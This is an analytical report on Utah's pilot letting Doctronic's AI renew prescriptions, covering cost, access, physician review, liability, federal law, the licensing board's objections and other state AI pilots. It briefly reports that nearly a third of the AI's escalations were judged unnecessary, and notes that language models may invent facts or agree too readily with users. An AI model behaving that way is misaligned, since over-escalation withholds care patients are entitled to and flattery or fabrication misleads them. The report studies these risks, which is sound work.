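At $4 per renewal, a patient who renews three medicines every 90 days would pay about $48 a year. A video visit with a Doctronic physician costs $39 or the insurance copay, and the physician can renew several medicines at once, with refills. AI renewal therefore saves little or no money over the company's own visits for someone with several prescriptions, but it saves more for someone with one. Compared with an in-person visit, it may also let the patient avoid a long drive and the loss of half a day's wages.

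Many people don't need a visit, because their clinic renews prescriptions by phone or online message at no charge. Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), points out that prescribers aren't paid for renewals that patients request by email, which add to an already heavy administrative load. She also expects cost to keep more patients away from visits as Medicaid coverage and insurance subsidies shrink.

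The $4 fee is a poor guide to what the service costs to run. According to Medical Economics, Doctronic said that the fee covered identity checks and record retrieval while the program grew, which leaves out the physicians who review the renewals. Executives expect the price to fall, perhaps with insurers paying or as part of a cheap annual membership. N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that if the company also sells to insurers, people should ask whether it is working towards patients' well-being or lower spending on drugs.

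### Who can use it

The Office's best argument about access is that 22.1% of Utah adults, by a rough count more than half a million people, have no primary care provider. The figure comes from a 2023 scorecard by the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation. The national estimates beside it range from 9.7% to about 25%, depending on the question asked. The low estimate comes from federal data on whether adults have a usual place to go for care, and the high one comes from a survey about having a primary care doctor. Someone who always goes to the same urgent care clinic has a usual place but may have no primary care doctor.

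Not all of these people could use the pilot, because it requires an existing prescription for a drug on the formulary. Someone who hasn't seen a clinician in years may have undiagnosed high blood pressure and no prescription to renew. The pilot is most likely to help people who recently lost their doctor by moving or changing insurance and still have a prescription from that doctor.

To sign up, users must also upload an ID and a selfie (Healthesystems, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot*, 2026), so they need a camera, an internet connection and some confidence with both. If Doctronic still requires a photograph of the pill bottle, anyone who has thrown the bottle away faces another obstacle. A daughter who manages her father's tablets could not pass the identity check for him unless he was there to take the selfie. Because both the patient and the pharmacy must be in Utah, a resident who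 runs out on a trip to Nevada can't use the service, even though being away from home is a common reason for missed doses.

Pavelle says that trouble with renewals most affects poor, rural and older Americans. Older and poorer people are also less likely to have a smartphone, so the sign-up may exclude some of the people he most wants to reach. Support for several languages should help others. The Office plans to study effects on particular groups of patients later. Downing worries that if the service does reach poorer patients, people on Medicaid could be left with the AI while richer patients keep seeing their own doctors in person.

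### Physicians' time

For every 100 requests that reach a decision in Phase 1, a physician reviews about 72 recommendations and handles 28 escalations, and a second physician rechecks six or seven of the disputed renewals. That comes to about 106 reviews, compared with about 100 for the same number of requests in an ordinary clinic.

The AI can therefore save clinicians' time in this phase only by shortening each review. It might do so, since the physician gets a completed interview and a drug interaction check. But a clinician who approves renewals from a queue may already spend very little time on each one, and Doctronic hasn't published how long its reviews take. The patient's own clinic has one fewer request to handle, but Doctronic's physicians do that work instead.

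Phase 2 would shorten patients' wait but wouldn't change physicians' workload much, because they would still review every decision afterwards. The large saving would come in Phase 3, when physicians would review only 5–10% of renewals. Out of every 100 requests, they would see the 28 escalations and about four to seven of the 72 renewals, or 32 to 35 in total. Most of that work would be escalations, nearly a third of which physicians considered unnecessary. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that updating the system could give patients more access to care. Making the AI less cautious would also save physicians' time, but only because more renewals would reach pharmacies without a physician having seen them.

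## Which laws were set aside, and who is liable if a patient is harmed?

A company that let software approve prescriptions in Utah would normally be practicing medicine without a license. Doctronic is allowed to do this because the Division of Professional Licensing has promised not to enforce certain rules against it. That promise doesn't bind federal regulators, and an injured patient can still sue.

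### The waived rules

Schedule A of the contract lists the exceptions. It lets Doctronic use its AI to authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription.

| Rule | What it normally requires | What the agreement changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed practice | Anyone who prescribes must have a license | The Division won't act against Doctronic for letting the AI authorize renewals |
| Telehealth: patient history | A provider with no established relationship to the patient can't prescribe solely from an online questionnaire or the patient's own account | The AI complies if it follows the interview and checks in Schedule B |
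| Telehealth: referrals | Providers must know the medical services near the patient well enough to make referrals | The AI complies if it follows the escalation rules |
| Telehealth: license | Providers must have an active license in good standing | The rule doesn't apply to the AI |
| Unprofessional conduct | Health professionals can face discipline for how they practice | The Division won't discipline a provider solely for being the named prescriber |

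The rule on patient history is closest to the critics' concerns because the AI relies heavily on what patients tell it. The exception depends on Doctronic following its own procedure. If the system skipped the Surescripts check, for example, the Division could enforce the rule again.

The protection for physicians covers only a Doctronic physician who appears on the renewal as the prescriber, does nothing else, and has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. A physician who reads and approves a request, as in Phase 1, probably isn't protected. The protection seems meant for autonomous renewal, when a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who has never seen it. Even then, a phone call with the pharmacist might end the protection.

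The contract also mistakenly places the conduct rules for physicians in title 59 of the Utah Code, which covers taxes, instead of title 58. The link in the document leads to the correct section, so a court would probably treat this as a typing error.

### What the state did not waive

Doctronic must follow every federal, state and local law that the agreement doesn't expressly waive. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy specified in the agreement that no privacy, cybersecurity or disclosure law is waived. Doctronic may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymous form. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* adds that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires the company to use only the minimum health information it needs.

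Patients keep any legal remedy they would otherwise have against Doctronic. Only the Division gave up any of its powers, and it gets them back if the company breaks the contract or if either the company or the Office ends it. Unlicensed practice can also be a crime in Utah, and no prosecutor signed the agreement, but a prosecution seems unlikely because Doctronic could show the state's written permission.

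### A bleed after a Phase 1 renewal

According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic has said publicly that its results show no adverse events, so liability is still a hypothetical question. Suppose Walter, who is 71, takes the blood thinner apixaban for an irregular heartbeat. He tells the AI that he has been taking ibuprofen for a sore knee and that his stools have turned black, a possible sign of bleeding in the gut. The AI should escalate his case, but it recommends renewal. A Doctronic physician approves it after a quick look, and Walter's pharmacist fills it. Ten days later he is in the hospital with a bleeding ulcer.

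**The physician** is the easiest person to sue. Walter would claim malpractice and would have to show that the physician owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor and thereby caused his injury. Having followed the AI's recommendation would be a poor defense. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts think a professional who confirms an AI's suggestion is still responsible for the decision.

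The physician would have a weak defense in Utah if they argued that Walter was never really their patient because the two had not spoken. In *B.R. v. West* (2012), the state's Supreme Court held that clinicians must take reasonable care when they prescribe, even towards people who are not their patients but could be hurt as a result.

Causation would be harder to prove because the ulcer was already bleeding when Walter asked for the renewal, and he may have had some of his old tablets left. He would have to show that a careful physician would have sent him for treatment in time to prevent the worst of the bleeding.

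Doctronic could be liable for its physician's mistake, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. Its liability would be less certain if the physician were an independent contractor or worked for a separate medical practice. Doctronic's proposal mentions a "Doctronic Physicians Group" but doesn't explain the group's legal status.

Walter could also sue Doctronic over the software itself, arguing that the company was negligent in testing or monitoring the AI, or that the AI was a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida held in May 2025 that a chatbot could count as a product in a defective design claim, despite disclaimers in the chatbot company's terms of service. The case settled in January 2026 before an appeal. Walter could cite the ruling, but it doesn't bind Utah courts.

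If he argued that Doctronic had failed to warn him of the risks, the company could try to rely on the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this rule, a drug or device maker usually has to warn the doctor, who is then responsible for warning the patient. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that the rule may still protect an AI developer when a physician uses independent judgment before the advice reaches the patient. But the defense would help Doctronic less than it would help an ordinary software company, because it would shift the blame to Doctronic's own physician.

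**The pharmacist** probably faces the least risk of liability. In *Schaerrer v. Stewart's Plaza Pharmacy* (2003), Utah's Supreme Court declined to require pharmacists to warn patients about the general risks of a drug that a doctor had prescribed. A claim would be stronger if the pharmacist had made a dispensing error or if Walter had mentioned at the counter that his stools were black.

**The state** would be hard to sue successfully. Utah law generally gives agencies immunity from claims over their decisions to grant licenses and approvals. Doctronic has also agreed to cover any claims against the Office or the Division that arise from its work under the agreement.

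### The same bleed after an autonomous renewal

Suppose the AI sends Walter's renewal directly to the pharmacy in Phase 3. The renewal has a Doctronic physician's name on it, but no physician has read his answers.

Walter could still sue the named physician, because the Division's promise not to discipline that physician doesn't affect private lawsuits. He could argue that the physician was negligent in lending a name and license to prescriptions nobody had checked. The physician would answer that the company made the decision and the state had approved the arrangement. The result is hard to predict, and some physicians may reasonably hesitate to serve as named prescribers.

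In Phase 2, the timing of the review would matter. If a physician read Walter's answers three days after the renewal and missed the black stools, there would still have been a week to prevent the hospital stay, so Walter could sue that physician for the poor review, much as in Phase 1.

Doctronic would become the main defendant. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the learned intermediary defense loses its basis when there is no clinician between the developer and the patient. Their analysis covers chatbots that advise patients directly and excludes Utah's renewals, but the same reasoning seems to apply. It is still unclear whether a court would treat the claim as malpractice, ordinary negligence or product liability, and Walter would have to prove different things for each. For malpractice, an expert might compare the AI's decision with a reasonable doctor's. For a defective product, he would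 need evidence about the software's design that only the company has.

Doctronic must keep a log of each decision the AI makes, and Walter's lawyer could ask a court to order the company to hand it over. But the company doesn't have to give patients the medical records that a telehealth provider normally would. Public Citizen wants medical boards to require accessible records of what an AI relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded.

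The pharmacist's position would also be weaker. The 2003 decision assumed that a physician had written the prescription, so Walter could argue that it doesn't apply when software decides. The pharmacist would reply that the renewal had a doctor's name on it. That reply would be less convincing if the renewal was also clearly labeled as AI-generated.

Insurance might cover a successful claim. Doctronic says it has a malpractice insurance policy that covers its AI, the first of its kind, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But the agreement with the state doesn't require the insurance or set a minimum amount.

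### Doctronic's terms of service

The company's terms of service could have made all these claims harder. The state had protected patients' right to sue in its agreement with Doctronic, but the terms are a separate contract between Doctronic and the patient. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to several provisions and proposed changes:

| Provision in the terms | What the Office proposed |
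|---|---|
| Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Delete it and put nothing in its place |
| The service creates no doctor–patient relationship | Delete this for AI prescription renewals |
| Damages are limited to $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | Don't apply the limit to claims over renewals in the pilot |

The Office also asked for changes to related disclaimers elsewhere in the terms. The same part of the terms denied liability for harm from delayed care or from misinterpreting the system's output.

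A patient who renewed one medicine twice in six months would pay $8 at $4 per renewal, so the most Walter could recover would be $200, far less than the cost of his hospital stay. The malpractice clause would also undermine Doctronic's insurance, because liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is legally responsible.

The Office reasoned that Doctronic was, in practice, "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure." The company's own proposal supports this. In it, Doctronic promised a medical assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow" (quoted in Aaron and Robertson, 2026, *The First AI Drug Prescriber*). That promise to the state would make it awkward for Doctronic to argue in court that it had provided no medical care.

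A court might have refused to enforce the terms anyway. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court invalidated a waiver that a hospital had required a patient to sign, largely because patients need care and have little power to negotiate. Utah's Supreme Court has since used the same test, though it upheld a waiver for a ski race. Even an unenforceable clause can discourage an injured patient who reads it from calling a lawyer.

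It is unclear whether Doctronic changed its terms. The Office wrote that the revisions "should be incorporated" into the agreement, but neither it nor the company appears to have announced that they were. The Office can insist on them, since the contract allows it to impose further safeguards and to end the pilot for any reason.

### Mello's analysis and the risk of wider use

Michelle Mello raised the problem with the terms in *JAMA Health Forum* in March, about seven weeks before the Office's memorandum. According to the summary of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, she credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including the physician review and the limits on using patients' data. She also criticized the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation. The Office has since started such an evaluation.

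Another of her concerns has no easy legal remedy. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for visits, where they can also check on other health problems or offer preventive care. If an AI renews Ruth's lisinopril, she may miss the appointment at which her doctor would have suggested a cancer screening. Ruth would then find it very hard to prove that the renewal had caused the missed diagnosis.

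Mello considers most of the drugs low risk and doesn't want the state to reject the idea. In *JAMA Health Forum*, she argued that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis" because many patients have trouble getting renewals. She told Stanford Law School that the courts haven't settled who is liable, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet."

She also warned about scope creep, telling Stanford Law School that people approve one use of AI and soon find they have let far more of it into medicine than they planned. Utah had just approved Legion's AI for psychiatric renewals, and Doctronic was in talks with Arizona and Wyoming. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that by October Utah was also launching pilots in acne care and postpartum physical therapy. Oskowitz told Perrone that he eventually wants Doctronic to order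 tests and analyze the results, so each doctor could manage thousands more patients.

The state has some limits on expansion. Each company needs its own agreement, and Doctronic may not use its legal exemptions for anything outside its proposal. But the Office's director can amend the proposal in writing after consulting the Division, without a new application or a public hearing. Expanding in steps would be reasonable if each step provided evidence for the next, but the state approved new pilots before Doctronic's had produced any results from autonomous renewal.

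### Does federal law require a human prescriber?

Utah can't waive federal law. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug." Dispensing it without such an order counts as misbranding, which can bring civil or criminal penalties.

Sara Gerke, I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh discussed this rule in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026. According to the excerpts in gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, they found it unclear whether the pilot complies and argued that federal law would override any state permission for unsupervised AI prescribing. Gerke, a law professor, was more definite in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Paper: Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*, saying that the plain meaning of the law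 is that a licensed human must authorize the refill, and that the pilot "might be a violation."

This objection applies mainly to the later phases, because in Phase 1 a licensed physician approves every renewal. For autonomous renewals, Doctronic could point out that a licensed physician is still the named prescriber. But Schedule A describes the AI as authorizing the renewal, and the physician might never see it.

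The company could also argue that the words "licensed by law" leave states free to decide who may prescribe. This is a better argument, since states do license prescribers. But Utah hasn't licensed Doctronic's AI. It has only agreed not to enforce the licensing rules, and a court could easily decide that this is not the same as granting a license.

If Gerke is right, pharmacies also face legal risk. The violation occurs when someone dispenses the drug, so a pharmacist who filled an autonomous renewal could break federal law even though Utah allowed it.

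A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the technology. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Rep. David Schweikert's *Bill would allow AIs to prescribe FDA-approved drugs*. It was still there in April 2026 and would have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

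Critics see the bill as a sign that current law doesn't permit AI prescribing. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the purpose given in the bill's official title is to "clarify" the law. The bill alone wouldn't make Doctronic's autonomous renewals legal, since the company would also need the FDA's authorization.

### Is the software a medical device?

Software can legally be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Most new devices that carry significant risk need FDA review before going on the market, and Gerke says this applies even to a pilot. She and her coauthors concluded that Doctronic's AI "should probably be considered a device." Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, went further, writing that the AI meets the definition in the FDA's guidance.

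Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions, mainly when those professionals can check the reasons for a recommendation themselves. In Phase 1, Doctronic could claim that its AI only advises a physician, although it also interviews patients. That claim would fail for autonomous renewal, because no physician would review the advice before the prescription goes out.

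Utah and Doctronic answer that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. That is true, but a state can regulate who prescribes while the FDA regulates the software that person uses, just as a state licenses surgeons and the FDA reviews their surgical robots. Doctronic's AI is unusual because it would be both the tool and the decision-maker.

The lack of FDA review helps injured patients in one way. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval protects device makers from many lawsuits under state law. Doctronic has no such approval, so it couldn't use that defense against Walter.

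### What the FDA has done

The FDA has not publicly tried to stop the pilot. In July, a spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots but was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell him whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Bressman had written in April that, according to the company, it had not yet communicated with the agency.

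The White House has also favored fewer restrictions on AI. In a December 2025 executive order, it told federal agencies to look for state AI laws that hinder innovation, according to Sheppard Mullin. Utah's pilot is an unlikely target because it loosens state rules. But the order doesn't change federal drug and device laws, so a later administration could enforce them differently.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks and monitor them after release. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. The Chamber supports this approach but doesn't want the FDA to extend it to software that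 doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

On these measures, Doctronic's AI would become riskier with each phase because it would act more independently. Risk would also depend on the drug, so the FDA could ask for much stronger evidence before allowing autonomous renewal of apixaban than of loratadine.

The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for oversight based on risk. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some lawyers doubt the agency has authority over software that performs a doctor's duties.

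The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A draft would show how the agency interprets the law, but FDA guidance isn't legally binding, and the final version often takes much longer. The pilot's extended term ends in October 2027, possibly before the FDA has decided whether Doctronic needed its permission.

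## Who should decide whether AI may prescribe?

While the FDA works out its position, Utah is deciding for itself whether AI may prescribe, and state bodies disagree about who should have a say. The Office of AI Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing approved Doctronic's pilot. The Medical Licensing Board, which advises the Division on physicians, took no part in that decision and later asked the state to suspend the program.

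### The Board's letter and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board wrote to the Office to recommend suspending the program immediately, pending further discussion. Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed the letter, making up 11 of the Board's 14 members. They supported the legislature's wish to explore AI but "strongly" objected to the state's approach. The Board had learned of the agreement only after patients could already use the system, and it wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before it starts.

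The Board also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients, but offered no evidence of a financial motive.

Mark Steinagel, who directs the Division, and Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, refused the next day. In their reply for the Utah Department of Commerce, they pointed out that a physician approved every renewal and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They denied that the state had any interest in a company's finances. They also reminded the Board that its role is advisory. In a footnote, they complained that the Board had written its letter outside a public meeting, against the intent of Utah's open-meetings law. The footnote may be right about the law, but that doesn't affect whether the pilot was safe. The state had not been very open either, since it announced the agreement more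 than ten weeks after signing it.

Steinagel and Boyd invited the Board to look at the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists who could review them, but none of these roles would let the Board stop a pilot. The Board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that the state's message was "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it."

The state had a good reason to refuse an immediate suspension, because in Phase 1 a physician could stop any bad renewal, but that reason does not apply in Phase 2. Steinagel and Boyd could have promised not to start Phase 2 without the Board's advice, but they said only that they planned to discuss progress with the Board as more data came in.

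### Whom did the state consult before the launch?

According to the reply, several medical professionals "rigorously reviewed" the pilot before it began and suggested many changes, and the state adopted a large number of them. Steinagel and Boyd didn't name the reviewers, but some review certainly took place, since Doctronic dropped several drugs on the advice of physicians or pharmacists.

This is compatible with the Board's complaint, because the state could consult individual doctors without telling the Board. Steinagel and Boyd didn't dispute that the Board had learned of the pilot late. They wrote that they looked forward to involving the Board more, and that Boyd had explained the safeguards at its March meeting, about five months after the signing.

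The state probably met its legal duty. State law requires the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to consult the relevant agencies on the terms of an agreement, and the Office named the Division as a party to this one. But the Division could easily have asked its own advisory board.

The early review also may not have been thorough. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards objected to particular drugs, the Office removed flecainide and proposed stricter rules for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone. Either the first reviewers missed these problems, or they raised them and the state went ahead anyway. The state could show which happened by publishing the reviewers' comments.

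The Office's current procedure is much closer to what the Board wanted. In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes four steps:

1. The Office examines the proposal and its risks.
2. Independent clinicians and an advisory network review it.
3. An AI working group from the Medical Licensing Board gives feedback.
4. The company revises the proposal, usually several times.

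Doctronic can't have gone through all four, because the state signed its agreement in October 2025 and the Board didn't set up its working group until 2026.

### The working group and the advisory group

The working group belongs to the Board. According to the State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, an undated set of slides, its job is to review what each AI would be allowed to do, examine the evidence that the AI is competent and make recommendations to the Board. The slides also list the lack of a defined pathway for Board review as a gap in current regulation. The group meets regularly with the Office, so it can raise concerns early. But if the Office disagrees, the group can only complain to the Board, which can only advise the Division.

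The State of Utah slides for the Board name 12 members of the Office's advisory group, including five physicians, a pharmacist and a physician assistant. Michelle Mello is one of them, which suggests the Office didn't choose only supporters. Another member is a partner at the investment firm SpringTide Ventures, and the slides don't explain how the group handles conflicts of interest.

These groups give clinicians more influence than they had in 2025, but the Office and the Division still make the final decision. Perrone reported in July that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing the program.

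### The case for medical regulators

The Board's supporters argue that a renewal is a medical decision, so the Board, which judges whether doctors are competent, should also judge whether an AI is. Public Citizen wrote to Boyd on 13 May that the Office "is not a medical licensing authority" and should defer to the Board on clinical practice and patient safety. The dispute over the formulary supports their argument, because the Office had to ask clinical experts whether a patient on chlorthalidone needs a potassium test.

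The critics agree that the pilot needs stronger medical oversight, but they want different things:

| Group | What it asked for | Could it accept autonomous renewal later? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Licensing Board | Immediate suspension, then discussion | Possibly; it offered to help find safe uses of AI |
| Public Citizen | Suspension, and a clinician who reviews each patient's circumstances | Apparently not |
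| American College of Physicians | No move to autonomous renewal without independent evidence | Yes, if the evidence is good enough and physicians still oversee the system |

Better results might therefore satisfy the College but not Public Citizen, whose first principle is that every renewal should be attributable to a licensed clinician who "meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances." Phases 2 and 3 would violate that principle however well the AI performed, because patients could have their tablets before any clinician looked at the case.

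The American College of Physicians set conditions that a company could in principle meet. It wants peer-reviewed studies in varied clinical settings with representative patients, and a system for reporting near misses as well as harm. Near misses matter because they are more common than injuries. If Doctronic's AI overlooked a bleeding ulcer and the physician caught it, the patient would not be harmed, but regulators should know about the error before removing physician review.

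Public Citizen also worries that physicians under pressure to work quickly will approve whatever the AI recommends. It wants companies to record when clinicians override the AI, and to stop using terms like "AI doctor," which suggest that the software has a license and a doctor's ethical duties. Bressman wrote that Doctronic markets itself as an AI doctor.

Adam Meier, health policy director of the Cicero Institute, told Perrone that the resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping control of prescribing. But the Cicero Institute is a think tank that favors AI, and its founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the AI software company Palantir. Neither side's interests settle the medical question. Smith's warning that a patient on a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription would be equally true whoever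 made it.

### The case for a supervised trial

The Office and Doctronic can argue that the only way to learn how well an AI handles renewals is to try it. If a physician approves each renewal, the state can collect data from real patients at fairly low risk. A ban would produce no such data and would leave in place a system in which some clinicians approve renewals with little review and some patients have no clinician. Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the state was interested in the proposal as a way to address a public health problem and use its health workers efficiently.

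Boyd also defends the Office's authority to decide. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, he calls the Department of Commerce "the entity that draws and redraws those lines all the time," referring to the legal limits on who does what in medicine. This is a good answer to the claim that only doctors should decide, because Utah's legislature, not its physicians, had the final word on whether pharmacists or nurse practitioners could prescribe. The legislature also created the Office and gave it the power to suspend rules.

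However, the argument for collecting evidence is much stronger for Phase 1 than for the later phases. The state should have good evidence that the AI is safe before physicians stop approving renewals in advance.

Besides a ban, another alternative to the pilot was to test Doctronic's AI silently in an ordinary clinic. Staff would have handled renewals as usual without seeing the AI's recommendations, and Doctronic could then have compared the two sets of decisions and checked the disagreements against patients' charts. The test would have needed time, a willing clinic, and patients' permission or another legal basis for using their data. But it would have put no patient at risk from a wrong renewal, and it would have provided the data that Bressman thinks Utah should have demanded before the launch.

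Elected legislators should decide how much risk to accept in return for easier access, because that is a political choice. The state also needs clinicians and statisticians who don't depend on Doctronic to establish the facts about whether the company's AI stays within that risk. A fair compromise would be to let the pilot continue but require the Board's consent, or at least its published advice, before any medication group moves to Phase 2.

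### Should an AI need a license?

Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he thinks an AI should have to qualify for it, as a doctor does. He compares Utah's approach to American medicine before the Flexner Report, a 1910 survey of North American medical schools that exposed how badly some of them trained students. Reforms followed, and every state now relies on similar national standards to license doctors.

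In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel D. Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed licensing AI, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Under their plan, an AI would have to meet training standards and pass competence tests before it could practice, and regulators would keep monitoring it afterwards.

Bressman argues that an ordinary medical exam wouldn't be enough because language models can do very well on exams and still fail with patients. They may invent facts, agree too readily with the user or answer the same question differently on different days. In a test for renewals, an actor could play Frank, the metformin patient, and insist that his kidneys are fine. The AI would pass only if it asked for his actual test result. Examiners would then repeat the conversation many times with small changes.

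Bressman would rather license generative AI than regulate it under the FDA's device rules, because it can do many different tasks, as a clinician can, while a typical device does one. That reasoning fits Oskowitz's plans for Doctronic better than it fits the pilot. Renewing prescriptions for a fixed list of drugs is a narrow task that regulators could test much as they would test a device.

Unlike a doctor's license, a license for AI would have to apply to a particular version, with new tests after any major update.

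### What each approach would have required of Doctronic

The Office presented the Board with four possible long-term models and asked for help evaluating them. It described each in only a few words, so the requirements below are partly inferred from how similar arrangements work for people, drugs and devices.

| Approach | What Doctronic would have needed before launch | What it had |
|---|---|---|
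| Bressman's license | Passing results on tests of renewal decisions, set by a national authority | A company study of urgent-care visits |
| Collaborative practice | A physician to supervise the AI under written rules on drugs, checks and referrals | Most of this |
| Physician-style licensure | An FDA evaluation of the AI's training, then a "digital residency" monitored by the state | No known FDA evaluation, but Phase 1 resembles a residency |
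| Clinical trials | A protocol with a comparison group, outcomes chosen in advance and rules for stopping | Phases and patient consent, but no comparison group |
| Lifecycle oversight | Initial tests, including for bias, and a plan to detect problems as the AI or its patients change | Logs, automated monitoring and monthly reports, but no published bias tests |

Collaborative practice would have delayed Doctronic least. In many states, a pharmacist can already manage a patient's medicines under a written agreement with a physician, who doesn't have to approve each decision. An AI could work the same way, even in Phase 3. But a pharmacist has a license and can notice when the written rules don't fit a patient. With an AI, patients' safety would depend more on the rules, and Doctronic's contract doesn't specify many of the thresholds.

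Physician-style licensure would probably have prevented the launch, because the FDA hadn't authorized any generative AI model. Bressman's plan would also have meant a long wait, since no national authority exists to set the tests. Delay is the main drawback of both approaches. If the AI is as good as Doctronic believes, patients would go without a useful service while institutions took years to agree on an exam.

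A clinical trial would have been the most direct way to find out whether patients do as well with the AI as with ordinary renewals. Lifecycle oversight would have imposed most of its requirements after the launch. It is good for detecting an AI that gets worse after an update, but it wouldn't have addressed Bressman's objection that regulators should measure the risks before patients face them.

The state could combine these approaches by requiring a test before launch, a trial during the pilot, and lifecycle oversight for any product that does well.

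### Utah's other pilots

Utah expanded its program before it settled on a model. By October 2026 it had approved three more companies whose AI could prescribe, as well as a physical therapy company.

| Company | What its AI may do | Physician review at first | Review later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew roughly 190 common medicines | One physician approves each renewal, for 250 prescriptions in each medication group | After the renewal, then a sample |
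| Legion Health | Renew certain psychiatric medicines | One physician approves each of the first 250 requests | After the renewal for the next 1,000, then a monthly sample |
| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | A physician approves each renewal | The AI may send renewals directly to the pharmacy |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and start treatment with creams or gels | Two physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients | After the prescription for up to 500 patients, then a 10% monthly sample |

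Expect Fitness, the physical therapy company, uses AI to design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women, not to prescribe medicines. Neither Expect Fitness nor August AI had started by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reported that Legion received its approval in April. The state justified the approval by saying that shortages of mental health providers leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. The Utah Department of Commerce explained that Legion's AI may renew prescriptions for antidepressants but not for antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. The AI must hand the case to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, or pregnancy.

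Legion's narrower list allows more specific rules. Leah, the patient with a new bipolar diagnosis, takes sertraline, which is on Doctronic's formulary. Doctronic's AI must escalate complex cases and possible harm from a medicine, but Legion's must watch specifically for mania, the danger she faces.

Nolla's AI can start a treatment, unlike the AI in the renewal pilots. The company calls it the first AI in the country with a state regulator's authorization to issue initial prescriptions. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reported that patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10–15 minutes. The introductory price is $4.99 a month.

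The AI can choose only from skin treatments that the company and the state have approved in advance, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid creams or gels. It may not treat minors, severe acne or anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and it may not prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. These limits make serious harm much less likely than with a blood thinner. Still, a face scan can't detect pregnancy, so that exclusion relies on the patient's answers.

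Accounts of Nolla's safeguards differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that one physician would approve each early prescription and that reviews would be daily in the second stage. The Office and the company both say that two physicians must approve each early prescription and that second-stage reviews are at least weekly. They are more likely to be right because they are the parties to the agreement.

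Independent review by two physicians would also show how often physicians agree with each other, a figure missing from Doctronic's results.

Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events to leave the first stage. If each patient counts once, the AI can have five disagreements in 100 cases, and a result of exactly 95% would be consistent with a true rate of about 89% to 98%. Legion must exceed 98% over 250 requests. The state has therefore set a lower bar for an AI that starts treatments than for one that continues them, though the mildness of acne creams may justify this.

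The state has learned something from the Doctronic dispute. Nolla worked with both the Office and the Medical Licensing Board before its launch, and practicing dermatologists reviewed the design. The Office says companies in the new acne and physical therapy pilots must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses autonomous operation and brings back full physician review. Companies in the program must also have insurance or their own funds to cover malpractice by the AI, and their terms may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

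### Hospitals and the next 40 proposals

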